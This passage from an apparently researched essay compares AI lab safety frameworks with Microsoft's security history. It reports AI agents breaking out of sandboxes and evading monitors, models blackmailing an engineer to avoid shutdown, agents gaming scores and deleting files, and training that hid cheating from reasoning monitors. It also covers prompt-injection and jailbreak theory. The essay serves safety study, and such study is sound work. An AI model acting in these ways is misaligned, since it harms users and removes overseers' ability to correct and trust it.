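| Google, September 2025 | Company councils | A model at a critical level without an adequate safety case |

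Microsoft's test was the easiest to check. People could argue about how severe each flaw was, but once they had settled that, they could count the flaws above the limit. Whether safeguards are "sufficient" or a safety case is "adequate" depends much more on judgement, so a chief executive can overrule a worried colleague without visibly breaking a rule.

### Commitments that changed

The labs have changed their thresholds and promises several times, sometimes as their models were getting closer to those thresholds, whereas Microsoft's teams were never supposed to relax their bug bar.

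In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through its usage rules. Five months later Google added harmful manipulation to its own framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a 2026 document about its legal duties, has a heading for harmful manipulation. EU guidance lists it among the risks that developers should assess, so the law may have restored something a voluntary policy had dropped.

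The same revision allowed OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had publicly committed the company not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. It replaced this commitment with both plans it expects to carry out regardless of what others do and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone. It reasoned that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

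*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the research organisation GovAI, accepts that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. It welcomes the new reports, though they rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It also warns that other labs may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and no competitor is close. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither situation includes a close race in which some labs are careless, which is when the temptation to cut corners would be greatest.

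Both promises also depend on the definition of "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model doesn't meet the second test if AI tools only keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed to half its usual pace, even though the tools have doubled the pace compared with what it would have been. The change is defensible because Anthropic wants the threshold to catch runaway acceleration, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach. The company's own board approves such changes, and this was the fifth version of the policy in under five months.

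Anthropic's written promises have been a poor guide to what it does. In the months after it dropped its old commitment, it froze most product features and then paused some training. In April it also kept a model called Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because of its hacking ability, though it made clear that its policy did not require this. But in August it concluded that a pause on its most capable models would be unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. Anthropic's managers have been willing to stop work, but outsiders have little to rely on if the managers or the finances change.

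### Four weeks for Astra

OpenAI's Astra is the best test so far of whether a framework can delay a release. Late on 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the model, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Evaluators later found that Astra could break out of a well-defended browser and run commands on the host computer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. OpenAI made the model generally available two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

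The framework slowed OpenAI's research and increased its computing needs. OpenAI attributes its two-week training pause partly to Astra and partly to the Hugging Face break-in, and it did not restart its largest run until 28 August. According to Fortune (2026), the company had never before paused parts of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI says its new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

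OpenAI never completely stopped developing Astra. Some training and testing continued under stricter controls, although the company's 2025 framework called for a halt until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could reasonably answer that it specified the safeguards as it went along. The framework had also promised an update before any model reached Critical, and on 18 August the company was still planning that update. It was therefore working out what counted as safe enough while a finished model waited for release, a situation Microsoft tried to avoid by setting its bug bar at the start of a project.

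OpenAI also released Astra with known weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for catching misconduct than its predecessor's, and that the model can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers tell it to. Astra did refuse 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and other filters back up those refusals. OpenAI judged that better behaviour overall outweighed the weaknesses. It may have been right, but outsiders can't look up a limit and check whether Astra stayed within it.

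OpenAI now requires models of this kind to pass a test of their behaviour before its own staff can use them. This change, made since the summer, may matter more than the delay because the worst incidents happened during testing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, also sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

A lab can also hold a model back without a crisis. In July 2025 Altman postponed a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish, because publishing them would be irreversible and he wanted more safety tests first. OpenAI released the model in August.

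### Evaluators inside the labs

Chief executives make the final decision in most of these arrangements, so it matters who can see what they decided and why. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, the employee-like access that Amodei had proposed in September. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

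A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They study OpenAI's model behaviour, safeguards and monitoring, each within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The protocols also cover disputes and conflicts of interest.

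Neither company has announced that these evaluators can block a release. Amodei compared such evaluators to bank supervisors, but bank supervisors work for an agency that can restrict the bank, whereas METR can only publish. Publishing still has some effect. In October METR reported weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents, and OpenAI has since extended that monitoring. The European Commission can restrict a model's sale, and an outside report could give it a reason to act.

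The ability to ask for a delay may matter more than the redactions. If OpenAI gets a report held back for a month, it could release a model like Astra before the public learns of the evaluators' doubts. Anthropic's policy has a similar gap. It gives outside reviewers of its risk reports 30 days to comment, but the chief executive doesn't have to wait for their comments. The White House accord requires the labs to hire auditors by the end of December. These auditors could close some of the gaps, but only if a bad audit has consequences.

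### Whether the discipline lasts

Microsoft kept its security rules but paid less attention to them over time. In September 2014, during a round of layoffs, it broke up its Trustworthy Computing group and moved the staff into other departments, though the SDL stayed mandatory. In 2023, hackers linked to China got hold of a digital key that Microsoft had created in 2016. They used it to forge logins to email accounts at 22 organisations and read the US commerce secretary's mail. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

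This case led the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private security specialists, to call Microsoft's security culture inadequate in April 2024. The board blamed a series of avoidable errors. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys after an outage in 2021, so a key it should have retired still worked. The board recalled Gates's memo and concluded that Microsoft had drifted from it. It also urged the company's leaders to consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until they had made substantial improvements, which is close to asking for another stand-down.

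The SDL governed how Microsoft wrote software, but much of what went wrong involved how the company ran its online services and managed its keys. By 2023 much of the risk had moved to those services, and reviewing new code before release would not have caught an old key. The labs have already had a similar problem. Their frameworks focused on releases, while their models escaped containment during tests.

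Microsoft launched the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023 and expanded it after the board's report. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told staff in May 2024 to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, much as Gates had in 2002. This time the company also tied part of its senior executives' pay to security. It assigned the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the work, four times the number it had trained for the Windows halt. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) lists changes such as keeping security logs for at least two years and collecting them centrally from over 99% of network devices.

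Six weeks after Nadella's message, Microsoft had to postpone Recall. The product was well under way by then, so the episode is weak evidence of the initiative's long-term effect, but it suggests that a clear order from the top takes time to change the work of a team with a launch date. The board can no longer check on progress because the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025.

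The labs' safety teams are newer and may be easier to reorganise. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team behind its framework in July, the month of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Even if the report was wrong, a lab that changes its framework every few months needs people with enough standing to object to the changes.

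Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in September 2026, ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of tasks. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around a restriction. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would plainly have broken that last rule, so it could serve as something like a bug bar for behaviour. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. It will then have to decide how often a model may break the code and still ship, and whether a security adviser can stop a release when a product team disagrees.

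## Why a learned behaviour is harder to remove than a coding flaw

Stopping a release only gives developers time to fix the problem. Microsoft's developers could usually fix a flaw once someone had shown it to them. A lab can retrain a model that behaves badly, but it can't be nearly as sure that the behaviour has gone. This is the most serious objection to the comparison with Microsoft, and it applies even to a lab with plenty of money and a strict release gate.

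### How Microsoft repaired the Code Red flaw

Code Red got in through a buffer overflow. A buffer is a fixed amount of memory that a program sets aside for some data. If the program copies in more than fits, the excess overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which may include the address of an instruction the computer is about to run. An attacker who chooses the excess carefully can make the computer run their own code.

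The security company eEye found the mistake in Microsoft's web server and reported it. Crandall (2002) explains in *Case Study* that the server first stored requests at one byte per character and checked that they fitted. It then converted some requests to a format that uses two bytes per character and copied them into a second buffer, without checking that this buffer was twice as big. A 150-character request, for example, would fit into 200 bytes at first and then need 300.

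Microsoft published *Unchecked Buffer in Index Server ISAPI Extension Could Enable Web Server Compromise* on 18 June 2001, more than three weeks before the worm, with a patch that added the missing check. The mistake was in one identifiable piece of code, and it broke the universal rule that a program should never copy more data into a buffer than the buffer can hold. The new check affected only oversized requests, so legitimate users lost no functionality.

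Testing the repair was also simple. An oversized request of random characters used to crash the server, so Microsoft could send one and see whether the server kept running. But a programmer hardly needed the test, because anyone who reads a correct length check can see that it stops every oversized request, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

Getting customers to install the patch was much harder. Nearly a third of the infected machines were still unpatched on 31 July, according to a survey Crandall cites. A lab that runs its model on its own computers has an advantage here, because it can replace the model for every customer at once.

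The patch did not fix similar mistakes elsewhere in Windows, one of which the Blaster worm exploited in 2003. Microsoft's *An Overlooked Construct and an Integer Overflow Redux* prints the code, a short loop that copied a computer's name until it reached a backslash, regardless of the destination's size.

Microsoft therefore also looked for ways to deal with many overflows at once. Its C++ compiler, which turns a programmer's code into something a computer can run, gained an option called /GS. This places a random number beyond a buffer and checks it before the computer returns to its earlier work. An overflow that reaches the return address changes the number first, so the program shuts down before the attacker gains control. Programmers only had to recompile their code. A Microsoft engineer wrote in the company's anniversary collection that a few such switches protected developers against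 "entire classes of exploits".

Burrell notes in *GS cookie protection effectiveness and limitations* (2009) that the option's default rules leave out some code that the compiler could have protected. Languages such as Java and C# normally check every write to a buffer. Howard points out in *Protecting Your Code with Visual C++ Defenses* that programmers like C and C++ for their speed and direct access to hardware, but that the same freedom causes many of the flaws.

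### A million bugs

Anderson used invented numbers in 2001 to show why fixing flaws one at a time does not keep attackers out. Suppose Windows 2000 contains a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. The tester would then find one bug for every 1,000 hours of work, on average. An attacker called Paddy tests for 1,000 hours a year, while a defender called Brian has 10 million hours.

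After a year, Paddy has found one bug and Brian about 10,000. (Anderson printed 100,000, but his assumptions give a tenth of that, which strengthens his argument.) Brian now knows about 1% of the bugs, so there is about a 1% chance that he knows Paddy's. After ten years, Paddy has found ten bugs and Brian still knows fewer than 10% of the total. Brian loses despite doing 10,000 times as much testing, because Paddy needs only one bug that Brian has missed.

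Removing a whole vulnerability class, meaning flaws with one underlying cause, works much better than finding flaws one at a time. Anderson supposed that 10,000 bugs, 1% of the total, matter for security, and that half of those might be overflows that a new compiler could remove. In this example, Brian would need about 69 years of testing to find half of the 10,000.

Even this gain has limits. Paddy would need about 100 people testing with him to find one security bug a year, and after the compiler change the same group would find one every two years. Defenders have to remove several classes of bug before an attacker's work becomes really difficult, which is roughly what Microsoft tried to do over the next two decades.

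### The same repair on a model

Suppose the lab with the coding agent now tries to stop it from changing files outside the permitted folders.

The lab can write down that particular rule, but it would struggle to write down the general one, which is something like respecting the limits the customer would want. An agent that can't download a file from one server should probably try another, but it should not look for a way around a block on its internet connection. Programmers can state the rule about buffers without knowing what a program is for, whereas whether an agent has gone too far depends on what it was asked to do and why.

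Next the lab has to find the fault. Billions of weights contributed to the wrong command, and the same weights help the model choose good commands, so no engineer can point to the weights that are wrong.

Retraining the model may change its behaviour well beyond files. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a well-behaved model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answers unrelated to code. Most of this effect disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. The model had apparently learned more about the sort of character who would write insecure code without a warning than about the code itself.

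The effect, known as emergent misalignment, varies a lot between models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) puts it at roughly 20% of responses for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 50% for the later GPT-4.1. A lab repairing a model would train it on good examples, and their effects can spread too. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reversed the damage with a few hundred harmless examples. But both the damage and the repair extended far beyond what the researchers had trained on, whereas a length check in a web server doesn't affect how Windows prints a document.

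The lab then tests its repair, but it can try only a tiny sample of the inputs customers might send. Models read text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences just 20 tokens long, and a coding agent may read an entire project. The lab's engineers also cannot check the weights, as Microsoft's could check a line of code, to confirm that no input will bring the behaviour back.

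Finally, the lab has no equivalent of a compiler option that would prevent all behaviour of this kind. Better training tasks are the best candidate, because a lab can reuse them for every later model. But they remove only the causes the lab knows about, and Anthropic looked for a single root cause of its own incidents and did not find one.

### What the training formula leaves out

The mathematics of training gives a more precise reason for doubting any repair of this kind. In the first stage, the training program looks for weights w that make the following number, called the loss, as small as possible:

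L(w) = −(1/N) × Σ log p(tᵢ | cᵢ; w)

Here cᵢ is a passage of text, tᵢ is the token that follows it, and p is the probability the model gave that token. The program averages the results over N examples. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

Later, graders score the model's answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) lists the main methods for this stage, including one called KL-regularised reinforcement learning. It looks for weights that make this number as large as possible:

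J(w) = average of r(x, y) − λ × D(w, w₀)

The grader gives a score r to the model's answer y to a prompt x. D measures how far the model's answers have drifted from those of the starting model w₀, and λ sets the size of the penalty for drift. Without this penalty, training might raise the model's scores but damage everything else it had learned.

L and J are both averages over the training examples, so inputs that never came up in training don't affect them. Two models could give identical answers to every training prompt even if one behaves well everywhere and the other attacks outside systems whenever it gets a hacking task with no solution, as long as training included no such task. Both models would get the same L and the same J, so training on either formula wouldn't favour the safe one.

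In practice, models usually handle new inputs sensibly. Statisticians can put limits on the average error if new inputs come at random from the same source as the training examples. That condition fails when an attacker chooses the input, or when customers start using a model for something new. A high average score can also include rare disasters. A model that scores 1 on all but 100 of a million tasks, and scores 0 on those 100 because it breaks into another company, has an average score of 0.9999.

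The penalty for drift creates a further problem, because the model that scores highest on this version of J can still give any answer that the starting model could. Its exact probabilities come from multiplying the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/λ), which is never zero, and then rescaling so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the starting model gives a harmful answer once in 100 attempts. The grader scores harmful answers 0 and harmless ones 1, and λ is 0.1. Perfect training would divide the odds of a harmful answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, leaving one harmful answer in 2.2 million attempts. A smaller λ would make harmful answers even rarer, but it could also make the model worse at what it did well before.

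All of this also assumes the grader is right. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* distinguishes an ideal score from the imperfect substitutes developers have to use. It finds that a fairly simple method, sampling several answers and favouring the highest-scoring one, comes close to the best possible balance between score and drift. If that holds for frontier models, labs have more to gain from better graders than from cleverer training algorithms.

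### Commands and data in one stream

Prompt injection is the clearest example of a flaw that programmers know how to prevent in ordinary software but not in a model. Databases had a similar problem. A website might look up a customer by taking whatever a visitor typed and inserting it into a command in SQL, a database language. A visitor who typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name could change the command, and perhaps copy the whole database.

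Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query. The website sends the command with a gap where the name should go, and sends the name separately. The database treats whatever arrives in the gap as a name, even if it looks exactly like a command.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in December 2025 that it is dangerous to expect prompt injection to have the same solution as SQL injection. In his article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model whether a CV meets some requirements, when the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives the request and the CV as a single sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. It has no separate place for commands, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

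Developers can mark where the CV begins and train the model to ignore instructions after that point. David C accepts that such methods make attacks harder. But the marks are also tokens, and ignoring the instructions that follow them is another learned behaviour, so developers can't be certain the model will always do it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and advises developers to limit what the model can do if an attack succeeds.

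He points out that buffer overflows also let an attacker's data run as instructions. Some processors can now label areas of memory as instructions or data and enforce the difference. Developers might similarly build a language model with separate inputs for commands and data. This would probably help, but the data would still have to affect what the model does. An assistant that reads an email about a postponed meeting is supposed to change the calendar, so it would still have to judge which emails should lead to a change.

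Even a flaw with a clean solution can last a long time. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s. By David C's account, attacks peaked around 2010, before years of breaches led to safer defaults. He fears that businesses are now adding AI to their products in the same careless way.

### How little it takes to bring a behaviour back

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, some prompt can bring out a bad behaviour that a lab has made rare but not removed completely.

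They score every sentence from −1 to +1 on some behaviour, such as politeness, and treat the model as a mixture of a bad component and a good one:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight α is the share of the bad component before anyone has typed a prompt. The theorem assumes that:

- α is greater than zero;
- the bad component's average score is never above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt;
- the two components are distinguishable, so that when the bad component writes another sentence, the log of the ratio between its probability under P₋ and under P₊ is more than β on average.

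Then for any small number ε there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. Its length in sentences is:

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β

The attacker builds this prompt from sentences that the bad component is likely to produce. Each sentence raises the odds that the text came from the bad component by a factor of roughly e^β. The odds therefore grow exponentially and soon overcome even a very small α.

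Wolf and colleagues tested Meta's Llama models and suggest that log 1/α lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives these prompt lengths:

| Starting weight of the bad component | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 in 66 million | 4.3 sentences | 1.1 sentences |
| About 1 in 11 trillion | 6.7 sentences | 1.7 sentences |

If the lab made the bad component another thousand times rarer, the attacker would need at most 1.4 more sentences. Generating 100 answers and showing only the best would add less than one sentence.

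Wolf and colleagues could not extract a real bad component from a model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used its sentences as prompts for the normal version. The normal version behaved worse as the prompts grew longer, and its good behaviour broke down after about three sentences, as their estimates implied. An initial instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

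The theorem is narrower than the paper's abstract suggests. It depends mostly on the mixture assumption, which requires the model to treat everything in the prompt as evidence about which component is generating the text. A model that learned to disregard hostile text, or to recover after a few bad sentences, might not meet this assumption. Nor would a model that misbehaved purely at random once in a million answers, since no prompt could make it misbehave more often. Wolf and colleagues have therefore not shown that every possible model can be broken, but they have given a good reason to expect little security from making a behaviour merely rare, at least in models that take their character from the conversation so far.

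### Finding a trait inside a model

Many models seem to work this way to some extent. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* describes simulated conversations with three openly available models. Conversations that resembled therapy, or that pressed a model about its own nature, gradually moved it from its usual role as an assistant towards other characters. Coding conversations did not, so this drift probably doesn't explain the break-ins by hacking agents.

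The researchers could measure the drift because they had found where it showed up inside the models, which weakens the objection that nobody can locate a learned behaviour. They studied activations, the numbers a model computes while it processes a particular text, rather than the weights. They recorded these while each model played 275 characters, and found that the main difference between the characters was how closely each resembled the ordinary assistant.

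Anthropic's earlier work on persona vectors used a similar method. Researchers start with a description of a trait, such as flattery, and collect model answers that show it and others that don't. They average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other to get a direction that corresponds to the trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that developers can use this direction to watch for the trait, or push the activations the opposite way to suppress it without retraining.

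In the assistant experiments, keeping activations within their normal range cut harmful responses by about half without lowering the models' scores on tests of ability. This is a useful safeguard, but a software patch that stopped only half of Code Red's attacks would have been inadequate.

Some results come closer to removing a whole class of misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a "toxic persona" pattern in activations that largely controls emergent misalignment and can help predict it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a pattern shared by four unrelated subjects, which was present in the model before any harmful training. Blocking that pattern in the activations during training cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to 0.0%, but blocking it in the weight changes made almost no difference. The researchers had found the trait in the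 model's activations, but not a set of weights they could correct.

*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* describes an earlier, less complete method of blocking such patterns, which reduced the problem about tenfold in one model and sixfold in another.

These are the best replies to the objection so far, and nobody could do any of this a few years ago. But the researchers had caused the misbehaviour themselves and knew what to look for, whereas a lab that has just discovered an unexpected behaviour may not know how to describe it. Inside the model, a tendency to keep hacking when a task has no solution may also look much like the persistence that makes an agent useful.

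### Microsoft never removed every flaw either

It would be unfair to expect AI to be free of flaws when software never has been. Howard's *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software* has a section headed "You'll Never Reach Zero Security Vulnerabilities". Soon afterwards, in 2007, a flaw involving a copying function called memcpy turned up in Windows code for animated cursors that dated back to Windows 2000. Microsoft's developers had banned several risky copying functions and replaced more than 140,000 uses of them for Windows Vista, but Microsoft's *How did THAT security vulnerability slip through?* explains that memcpy was not on the list.

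Microsoft's code scanners and fuzz testing both missed the ANI flaw, according to Computerworld's *Microsoft explains how the ANI bug got baked into Vista*. James Forshaw, an outside researcher who has studied Windows for two decades, wrote in Microsoft's anniversary collection that exploitable bugs have become harder to find but there are more places to look.

A lab could therefore have a Trustworthy Computing moment without producing a perfectly behaved model, but its repairs would need to add up, as Microsoft's did. Microsoft could carry the corrected cursor code into every later version of Windows, and it banned memcpy in 2009. A lab that trains its next model from random weights can keep its data, graders and tests, but the new model has to learn the corrected behaviour again.

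## What retraining achieves, and how far tests can show it

Retraining often makes a model misbehave much less in tests. It is harder to know how the model will behave once customers have it. The number of tests a lab can run is a tiny fraction of the number of requests a popular model will receive, and recent models often detect signs that they are being tested, which may change how they behave.

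### Good examples and good reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, some models tried to blackmail an engineer after reading in a company's email that he was about to shut them down and was having an affair.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of Claude. The researchers scored Claude Sonnet 4 on three honeypots, tests that give a model a tempting chance to do wrong. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and on average it did so 22% of the time.

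The obvious remedy, generating thousands of similar dilemmas and training only on answers in which the model behaved well, did surprisingly little. Training on answers in which the model also explained its good behaviour worked much better. The researchers produced these answers by adding instructions to think about ethics, then deleted the instructions before training.

| Training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards (approximate) |
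|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, with good behaviour and reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas of the same kind, with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

The most encouraging result came from training on the advice conversations, in which a user asked whether to break a rule or get around oversight for a good cause. The model gave advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. It used no tools and faced no dilemma of its own in these conversations, but training on them improved its behaviour in tests where it had to act. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without the step in which Claude rewrote its drafts to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

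This is a good reply to the worry that a lab can fix only the cases it already knows about. Sonnet 4 also finished the first stage of its training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so it could not have learned about the scenario during that stage.

Training directly on the dilemmas worked less well than the table suggests, because it lowered the test score without reducing misbehaviour in a broader automated audit. Kutasov and colleagues call this risky, since most of the problem remains and the lab has lost one way of detecting it. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. The model almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training.

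The researchers also looked for a cause. They concluded that training had mostly not rewarded this behaviour by accident, since more reinforcement learning made even an untreated model behave better. They thought a gap in the training was more likely. Nearly all of Claude's safety training had been ordinary chat, so a model in charge of an email account would rely on what it had learned earlier, probably from science fiction. Consistent with this, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

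So a lab can sometimes do something like Microsoft's root-cause analysis on a learned behaviour. But Kutasov and colleagues do not think these methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks reward cheating. Training that rewarded cheating was probably part of what went wrong before the break-ins of 2026.

### Lower rates in newer models

Anthropic has also reported a large improvement in behaviour that more closely resembles those break-ins. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

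That is a twelvefold fall between two models released a few months apart. Opus 5.5 scored 3.3%, practically the same as 3.1%. A lab would need about 120,000 independent runs of each model to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small.

Nobody can tell from these figures alone which change in training lowered the rate, because the models differ in many ways. Kutasov and colleagues could conclude that reasons mattered because they compared versions of one model trained on different material. Anthropic may know more about Mythos 5.2 than it has published.

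Outside testers have found low rates too. Gray Swan, an AI security company, measures how often agents fool a scoring system instead of doing the job. In one of its scenarios, an agent told to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of the tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that making agents capable does not inevitably make them cheat.

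But progress on one behaviour often comes with a setback on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than Opus 5, but those about surveillance and influence operations worse. When tested as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more likely to lie when instructed to.

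### Training that hides a fault

Retraining can also make a problem less visible without making it smaller. Google found an example by accident when, in one small training run, a penalty meant to discourage cheating also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any model that Google sells. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this example as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning.

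Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate cheating became 26% more common. The share of cheating cases in which the model did not mention its cheating rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run where the penalty could not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

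If the 26% is a fair measure of how much cheating increased, then for every 100 cheats at the start there were 126 at the end, and silent ones rose from about 11 to about 46. A lab that watched only the written reasoning would have thought the training was going well. This was one small run, but the comparison run makes it fairly convincing evidence that the penalty caused the silence.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why training might do this even when nobody makes a mistake with the penalty. Suppose a model earns a reward for finishing a task and loses some of it when a monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Call the average reward for working within the rules h and the average for breaking them v. If the monitor catches a violation with probability q and the penalty is c, reinforcement learning favours breaking the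 rules whenever:

v − qc > h

With invented values of 0.9 for v, 0.4 for h and 1 for c, the monitor must catch more than half of all violations to make obedience the better option for the model. If the task has no honest solution, h is zero and the monitor must catch more than 90%. A larger penalty lowers these thresholds, but it also gives a model that breaks the rules a stronger incentive to evade the monitor. Training can therefore make a model better at evasion, which reduces q and may leave the model less safe than before.

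Baum doubts that separate safety training would fix this, because a model that can distinguish safety training from ordinary tasks could learn to follow the rules only during safety training. Baum is reasoning from incentives, not from an experiment, and the results on advice conversations suggest that good behaviour sometimes carries over. But the argument fits what AISI saw in Mythos 5, which could write that an attack would hurt real people and then carry it out.

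Good behaviour may also spread less readily than bad. Betley and colleagues produced broad misbehaviour by training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, whereas training Claude on 10,000 examples of good behaviour in one kind of dilemma barely improved its behaviour in very similar ones. This doesn't always hold, since other researchers undid such damage with a few hundred harmless examples. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside models) at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had described some of the exceptions seven months earlier, so Anthropic evidently doesn't think those methods have solved the problem.

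### Counting flaws and counting failures

Microsoft had a rough but useful measure of its progress. Outside researchers reported vulnerabilities, Microsoft published a bulletin when it fixed them, and anyone could compare the number of bulletins for one version of a product with the number for the next. Its new web server, for example, needed only one bulletin in two years.

The vulnerability counts were imperfect, because they rose when people looked harder and left out flaws that attackers kept secret. But a vulnerability is in the code whether or not anyone is looking for it, and a second researcher can confirm it. Many people outside Microsoft had their own reasons to look for flaws in Windows, so Microsoft could not get a low count simply by testing less.

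A model's faults are harder to count. If an agent breaks out of its sandbox in 50 of 1,000 tasks, that could be one fault or 50, and there is no agreed way to decide. Labs report rates instead, and a rate depends heavily on which tasks the tester chose. A developer could halve its failure rate by adding 1,000 tasks that give the agent no reason to break out. Labs also replace their models every few months, so outsiders have little time to build a record of each one.

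Counting real incidents avoids having to choose test tasks, but the count still depends on how hard people look. Labs found most of the known incidents of 2026 by searching old logs, so a lab that searched less would have reported fewer.

### What a clean record leaves open

Suppose a lab has retrained its model and then runs 10,000 tests without a single failure. If the model really fails at a rate p, and the tests are independent of each other, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually reject a value of p if it would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives is the one for which:

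(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The lab with the coding agent therefore needed 30,000 tests, because it required fewer than one attempt in 10,000 tasks.

| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures this would mean in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
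| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

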